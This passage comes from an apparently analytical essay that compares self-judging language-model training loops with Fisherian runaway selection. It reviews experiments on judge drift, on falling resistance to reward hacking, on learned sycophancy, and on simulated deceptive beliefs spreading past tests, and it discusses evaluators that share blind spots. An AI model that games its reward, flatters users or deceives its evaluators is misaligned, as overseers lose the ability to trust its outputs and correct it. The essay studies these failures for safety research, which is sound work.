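### Freezing, slowing and correcting the judge

If the trouble comes from the judge changing over the rounds, keeping it fixed should help. Sarr tried this and several less drastic modifications in the small loop. The table shows the outcome of each version.

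| Judge | True quality of answers | Judge's correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Trains as often as the writer | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen after its initial training | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Average of several judges | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Goes back towards its starting point at intervals | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Trains once for every ten updates to the writer | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Trains once for every ten, with occasional true scores | 1.98 | 0.72 |
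| Gets true scores throughout | 2.21 | 0.99 |

Freezing the judge kept it as accurate as at the start, but the writer ended up hardly better than in the basic loop. The judge's original mistakes remained, and the writer learned to exploit them. Updating the judge slowly worked better than either freezing it or updating it quickly. Occasionally providing true scores for a small random sample of answers improved results a little more.

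The differences between the practical methods are less certain than the table suggests. Sarr tried several settings for most methods and reported the best, which favors methods with more settings. One of the five basic runs also got stuck on a much worse answer and lowered the average. Averaging several judges removed this bad run and reached 1.75 without improving on the good ones, so only results well above 1.75 suggest a real gain. The last row is an upper limit because it uses the true score of every answer, and a developer who had those scores would not need a judge.

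Wang and colleagues used the previous judge to steady the current one. Their method, CREAM, measures how many pairs of answers the two judges put in the same order. Ordinary preference training pushes the model to favour the preferred answer as strongly as it can. If the judges agree on 73 per cent of pairs, CREAM trains the model to favour the preferred answer with a probability of only 73 per cent. The model therefore learns little from the judges' choices when they disagree a lot.

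With this change, Llama-3 reached 83.7 per cent accuracy after three rounds of self-judging and still had 82.7 per cent after five, by which point the plain version had fallen to 68.6. Successive judges also agreed with each other more often, on 73 and then 92 per cent of pairs. Llama-2 ended at 50.5 per cent with the change and 40.1 without it. An outside judge with access to correct answers raised Llama-2 to 59.4 per cent, so steadier self-judgment achieved only part of the improvement possible for the weaker model.

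CREAM's check guards against a judge whose rankings change between rounds, but an arbitrary preference can be consistent. A judge that gave every joke the same bonus in every round would pass, and the jokes would keep increasing. A judge whose bonus grew would also pass, as long as it ranked the answers in the same order. The check therefore can't detect a runaway, although it may slow one that starts from noisy judgments.

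An external test of the judge covers more of this gap. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system that keeps its evaluator fixed within each phase of training. At a checkpoint, a new evaluator can take over only if it does better on trusted examples with known answers, and the system then discards the old evaluator's scores. The judge therefore changes slowly and is also corrected from outside. The researchers report that a panel of AI judges accepted the system's scientific papers 1.78 to 1.86 times as often as those of earlier self-improving agents.

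They did not follow a trait, so the result can't show whether the system kept useless habits out. The panel's judges were AI models, so part of the advantage could come from a style that such judges prefer. Trusted examples also expose a bias only if it causes wrong verdicts on those examples. For instance, a judge's slight preference for jokes might never change its verdict on a mathematical proof.

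### Answers to the four questions

No experiment has a yes for all four questions. Some have a clear no, but others did not measure what a runaway would change. The table also includes the five rounds over which Hahm and colleagues tracked the word "AI".

| Experiment and trait | Did the trait move? | Did the preference move? | Did the pace quicken? | Did the trait pass its starting range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
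| Yuan and colleagues: answer length | Yes, it more than doubled | Not measured | Yes, but over two rounds with unequal data | Not reported for single answers |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*: answer length, under control | Very little | Not measured over the rounds | No | No sign of it |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*: generosity of verdicts | Yes, from 4.1 to over 4.7 | Yes, from 63 to 98 per cent | Too few measurements | No, the scale ends at 5 |
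| July 2026 project: gambling and insecure code | Yes | Unclear, because agreement also depends on the candidates | No, it levelled off | No, the scale ends at 1 |
| Hahm and colleagues: the word "AI" | Yes | The evidence for favouring the word weakened | No, it slowed | Not measured |
| Roe and colleagues: seven traits, imitation | Rarely upwards | No judge | Not reported | Possibly, in text that had broken down |
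| Roe and colleagues: preference training from the newest model | Yes | The rule stayed fixed, but its pull grew with the trait | Not reported | Probably, in the extreme runs |
| Sarr: a few answers crowding out the rest | Yes, until the third round | Yes, towards those answers | No | No, the set of answers is fixed |
| Wang and colleagues: no single trait, only accuracy | Accuracy fell | Yes, but with partly reversed rankings | Yes, for the loss of accuracy | Not measured |

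## Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

None of these experiments showed all four signs of a runaway. They may have been too short or measured too little to catch one, or self-judging models may lack something that Fisher's process needs. Comparing the two processes part by part helps tell which is more likely. A few writers have compared sexual selection with AI systems, but not with self-judging models.

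### Earlier comparisons

*Is Fisherian Runaway Gradient Hacking?* (Kidd, 2022) compares the peacock's tail with gradient hacking, a hypothetical failure in which a model acquires its own goal and steers its training to protect that goal. Kidd concluded that the two differ because no peahen plans for tails to grow. The tail does show that a step-by-step search can favour an easily seen sign of fitness so strongly that harmful traits follow. Kidd also noted that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, has no population and may be less likely than evolution to get stuck on a poor solution.

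Lorec's 2024 post *sexual selection as a mesa optimizer* describes sexual selection as a second search running inside natural selection. Each generation's matings produce the mates among which the next generation chooses, so sexual selection "can generate its own synthetic training data". A self-judging model generates training data in much the same way. Lorec saw sexual selection mainly as a source of improvement, since constant competition for mates could make a species adapt faster.

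*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) put language models in a simulated world where all agents survived but had to compete to reproduce. Attacks made up 9 to 14 per cent of actions when agents competed to survive, but disappeared when they competed to reproduce. The models' weights didn't change during the simulation, so it shows how models behave when they compete for mates, not how selection changes a model.

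Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, come closest to Fisher. They use the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average of any trait, to follow a model through reinforcement learning:

change in average trait = covariance of (growth, trait) + average of (growth × change in trait)

Growth here is the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. The first term measures selection, which raises the average when answers with more of the trait gain probability. The second term measures changes in the trait of an individual answer. It is zero for a trait that depends only on the text, since an answer with two jokes always has two jokes.

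Soubki and colleagues call it *trait hitchhiking* when training amplifies or suppresses a trait that the reward doesn't target. Their opening example, the long-tailed widowbird, fits the idea poorly. In the 1982 experiment they cite, males with extra feathers glued to their tails mated more often, so the hens were responding to the tail itself. The paper's own experiments used a fixed reward, so they cover selection on a trait but not the other half of Fisher's process, a preference that evolves along with the trait.

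### Inheritance

The Price equation also applies to preferences. Birds that carry genes for liking long tails tend to carry genes for long tails as well, so they leave more descendants and the preference spreads by selection. A self-judging loop has thousands of competing answers in each round but only one judge, so the judge's preference can't spread this way. The equation's first term, the covariance, is zero because there are no other judges with different preferences. Any change in the judge's preference has to come from the second term, as a side effect of training on the winning answers.

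A judge whose preference shifts because its writing has shifted is in much the same position as the hens in Lande's equations. Those equations don't reward a hen for her preference, and the average preference changes only because tails do. The judge isn't rewarded for its preference either, which seems to be a serious break from Fisher's explanation, in which the preference spreads through the hen's attractive sons.

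The remaining difference is that the side effect is less reliable in models. Choosy mating always increases the covariance between tail and preference, whereas training can move a judge's preference either way, as it did in the two model families that Nik Khah and Bahreini tested. So a runaway is possible in some models, but the training procedure does not push models in general towards one.

A developer could restore the missing part of Fisher's argument by running several self-judging loops and continuing only with the best model. Each surviving model would bring its judge with it, so judges would spread when their models won, as a mating preference spreads through attractive sons.

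### Variation and range

Fisher's process needs variation to select from (*Beauty beacon*, 2023). Mating helps maintain that variation by combining genes from two parents.

Suppose 100 genes affect tail length, each with a long and a short version, and for simplicity each bird carries one copy of each gene. One parent has the long version of genes 1 to 60, and the other has the long version of genes 41 to 100. Their chicks also have 60 long versions on average, but about one in six has 65 or more, and so a longer tail than either parent. Selection can then favour those chicks.

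A self-judging loop usually has a single lineage, with each model descending from the previous one. Sampling several answers provides variety, but only as much as the current model can produce. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) compares training on a model's own output to passing a language through a chain of learners, which gradually removes unpredictable variation. In models, rare outputs disappear. A runaway depends on these outputs, because the most extreme answers are rare when they first appear.

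Soubki and colleagues illustrate the limit with a small simulated model that had 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts. A trait that tended to occur in better answers became more common even though the reward ignored it, but it couldn't appear if none of the possible answers had it. Mutation can produce a longer tail than any in the population, whereas this model could only change the probabilities of answers it already had.

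Real language models are less restricted, because they write word by word and give almost any text some probability. Suppose an answer has ten places where a joke could go, and the model puts a joke in each 5 per cent of the time. The average answer has half a joke, and only about one in 16,000 has five or more. If training raises the rate to 50 per cent, the average answer has five jokes. Training has only changed probabilities, but a developer would probably never have seen an answer like the new typical one at the start.

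Combining habits has much the same effect as combining genes. Without something new, both reach a ceiling, at ten jokes for habits and 100 long versions for genes. Selection also reduces variety at each step, which limits the model sooner. In one experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features of a model's internal activity, chosen by how closely each correlated with correct answers. The features stopped changing after three to five of the 20 training steps, although accuracy on the training problems kept improving.

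A developer can add variety by making word choice more random, though this also produces nonsense. Another way is to mix in answers from an older model, which restarted a stalled trait in the July 2026 project. The basic loop does neither automatically.

### What a verbal habit costs

A long tail burdens a peacock every day, but a favourite word does almost no harm to a model's answers, because an answer that mentions a goblin can be just as correct as one that doesn't. This puts c close to zero in Lande's condition, so even a weak coupling could start a runaway.

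Kidd suggests making the outside pressure in training stronger than the pressure from within, just as fiercer predators would keep tails short. A task score could supply that outside pressure, but only against traits that lower the score. In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that train without outside data. In one system, R-Zero, one agent sets problems, another solves them, and a program checks the solutions. The table shows results for two model sizes before training, after training, and after training with an outside supervisor.

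| Model | Coding score | Mathematics score | Harmful requests that succeeded | Resistance to reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, before | 53.2 | 32.6 | 20.1% | 56.1% |
| After R-Zero | 55.0 | 39.1 | 16.0% | 29.3% |
| After R-Zero with supervisor | 56.3 | 37.3 | 10.0% | 53.7% |
| 8 billion parameters, before | 61.2 | 39.2 | 19.2% | 61.0% |
| After R-Zero | 65.5 | 44.7 | 12.8% | 34.1% |
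| After R-Zero with supervisor | 64.6 | 44.9 | 7.9% | 73.2% |

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Both models got better at their tasks while their resistance to reward hacking fell by almost half, so the task score didn't keep this trait in check the way predators can in runaway selection. However, fewer harmful requests succeeded after training. The resistance figures are all consistent with a test of only 41 cases, which would make small differences unreliable, though these drops are large. In a second training system, resistance fell in three of four models and rose in the other.

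The supervisor is a separate language model that reviews the problems, reasoning and results, and adds comments to the instructions of the model in training. It restored most or all of the lost resistance and changed the task scores only slightly. It resembles a predator more than the task score does, because it can respond to things the score doesn't measure.

User complaints and developers' interventions act more slowly than predators. A hawk kills a conspicuous male before he breeds, but complaints arrive after a company has released a model, and perhaps after it has started training the next one, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. But a developer can remove the cause completely, which a hawk cannot do.

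Soubki and colleagues suggest that developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward during training, in proportion to the unwanted trait. The penalty would serve as c. They didn't test it, and it works only for traits that someone has already noticed and can measure.

### Written standards and replaceable judges

A developer can tell a judge in writing what to reward, which nobody can do with a hen choosing a mate, and can read the judge's verdicts, freeze it or replace it. A written standard can also specify an amount. One reader of Kidd's post objected that if all hens preferred a certain tail length, each hen would do best to choose a male near that length, which is stable. The objection holds when the preference is for a fixed amount, but runaway needs a preference for more. An instruction such as "at most one joke" rules that out if the judge follows it.

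*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in controlling how a judge changes. Its system edits the code of agents that run on a language model, rather than training the model's weights, and keeps an archive of many versions. Each version contains agents that do a task, such as writing papers, and evaluators that grade the work.

The current evaluator stays fixed within each phase while challengers are tested on trusted examples, such as papers with known accept or reject decisions. A challenger takes over only if a cautious estimate of its score on those examples is higher than the current evaluator's. In a control experiment, Iacob and colleagues kept the old evaluator's scores instead of erasing them, and the ranking of the agents hardly changed.

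A preference could spread through this archive much as a mating preference spreads through a flock of birds. In two coding experiments, 83 and 90 per cent of the accepted edits changed code that the coder and the reviewer shared, and the system mostly builds on versions whose descendants do well. A reviewer can therefore spread because it comes with a good coder. But the system uses a reviewer's verdicts only if it beats the current reviewer on the trusted examples, so a coder's success can't get its own reviewer adopted. In Fisher's process there is no such test, and a preference that spreads along with a trait goes on to select for that trait.

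The safeguard has gaps. In the comparison system, where evaluators stayed frozen, a reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues used their changing evaluators, rewarding later reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates and agreed with 80 per cent of the known decisions, fewer than the lenient reviewer did. But equal acceptance rates are right only if the two kinds of paper are equally good, and no human reviewers assessed the AI-written ones.

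Reviewers also disagreed widely about what a good paper is. Four reviewers' acceptance rates for papers by the same AI writer ranged from 1 to 64 per cent. Iacob and colleagues' writers did 1.78 to 1.86 times as well as that writer, averaged over the four. One of the four reviewers came from their own system. Without it, the advantage falls to between 1.6 and 1.7 times, so most of the gain doesn't depend on that reviewer's preferences, though it may still depend on preferences that AI reviewers share.

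In a blog post about the system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that trusted examples stop the evaluator from drifting but also limit it to what those examples can measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues more generally that models and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots. Even a judge that is easy to inspect can have a blind spot that its inspectors share.

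### When the judge tracks real merit

A judge may favour a trait because it goes with good answers, as the good genes hypothesis proposes for tails. The coding results support this. Adding a reviewer that changed between phases raised the share of new programming tasks that the best agent solved from 75.0 to 82.1 per cent. Tests decided which solutions were correct, so the reviewer's preferences must have helped the search somewhat. The evidence is thin, though, because the percentages fit 112 attempts, which would make the difference only eight solved attempts.

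The results for mathematical proofs are harder to interpret. The best proof writer that the system found averaged 4.33 out of 7 across three graders, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed program. One of the three graders came from the same system. Without it, the system's proof writer scored 4.03 and the hand-designed program scored 4.08. The system's own grader may have favored the kind of proof that its writers had learned to produce. But its scores also matched human marks most closely on a separate test, so it may have detected real improvements that the other two missed.

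Even a judge that mostly rewards merit can escalate an arbitrary trait once the answers it compares no longer differ in merit. Mattsson (2025) points out in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment* that when both answers to a mathematics question are correct, choosing between them reinforces something else, such as brevity or an authoritative voice.

Suppose a judge's score is an answer's quality plus 0.2 points per joke, and quality and jokes vary independently. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between score and jokes is about 0.2. If training makes the answers almost equally good, so that the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.1, the correlation rises to about 0.9. Selection for jokes is then more than four times as strong, although the judge's bonus per joke hasn't changed.

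A developer who saw jokes spreading faster and faster could easily mistake this for Fisher's process. The fixed-pairs test would distinguish the two, because the bonus would stay constant. This also means a loop can become more vulnerable to useless habits as its model gets better at the task, at least until the jokes stop varying too.

### Dispositions as traits

A useless word is harmless, but the trait could also be a disposition, meaning a tendency to act a certain way across many situations, such as taking risks or deceiving people. A judge can select for a disposition only if the candidate answers differ in it and the difference affects something the judge scores. The judge doesn't have to recognise the disposition.

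Risk-seeking is the simplest case because an answer that chooses the gamble is visibly different from one that doesn't. Coupling is also plausible, since a model that has learned to choose gambles when it answers may also score them higher when it grades. This is uncertain, though, because Chae and colleagues found that models barely favoured their own selections when grading them.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, can spread even when the judge rewards only correctness. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model for 100 steps on arithmetic questions with four possible answers, rewarding only correct answers. Each prompt included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", which was right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. They then tested the model on 512 questions with wrong hints, to see whether changing the hint changed its answer.

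When at least half of the training hints were right, the model learned to follow almost every wrong hint. When 10 or 25 per cent were right, or there were no hints in training, it hardly followed wrong hints at all. This is probably because a hint that is right half of the time is more reliable than a random guess among four options, while one that is right a quarter of the time is no better. Following hints earned rewards during training, and the model kept doing it when the hints were wrong. The reward included no preference for agreement that could grow, so this is an example of selection but not of runaway selection.

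In principle, a disposition that shows only in a model's internal activity could spread if it is associated with winning answers. The internal features that Soubki and colleagues tracked generally became more active if they had initially been associated with correct answers, and less active if with wrong ones. Within each step, the covariance in the Price equation predicted these changes almost exactly. Soubki and colleagues didn't investigate what the features represented, so their results don't show that any particular disposition spreads this way. Subliminal learning is another possible hidden route, though the effects that Kim and Choi measured were small.

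Deceptiveness is a harder case, because a judge would normally mark down any deception it noticed, so deceptive answers win only if they look like good ones. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies this in populations of simulated models, each with a set of beliefs. Every belief has a test score and a true value, and a deceptive belief scores well on the test but does harm. Models with higher test scores leave more copies.

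If test scores and true values are unrelated, a quarter of the beliefs are deceptive at the start, and in Eicher's simulations that share rose to about 35 per cent. If the test measures true value perfectly, no belief can be deceptive. At a correlation of 0.8, about a tenth of the beliefs are deceptive at the start, and the share that became permanent varied from run to run. Selecting more strongly for high scores made little difference to the final share. When Eicher combined better evaluators, tests that changed to target suspicious beliefs, and mutations, deception fell significantly without a drop in test scores.

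The evaluators in Eicher's simulation never develop a preference for deception. They change only when the simulation makes them more accurate, and deceptive beliefs spread because the test doesn't distinguish them from good ones. The result is lock-in rather than escalation, since mutations only swap in beliefs from a fixed pool.

A runaway would need a judge that favored deceptive answers more strongly after each round of training on them. This could happen if the training made the judge worse at spotting deception, or if the judge began to share the aims that the deception served. None of the experiments described here tested either possibility. A developer could test for them by running the fixed-pairs test on honest and deceptive answers whose facts people have already checked.
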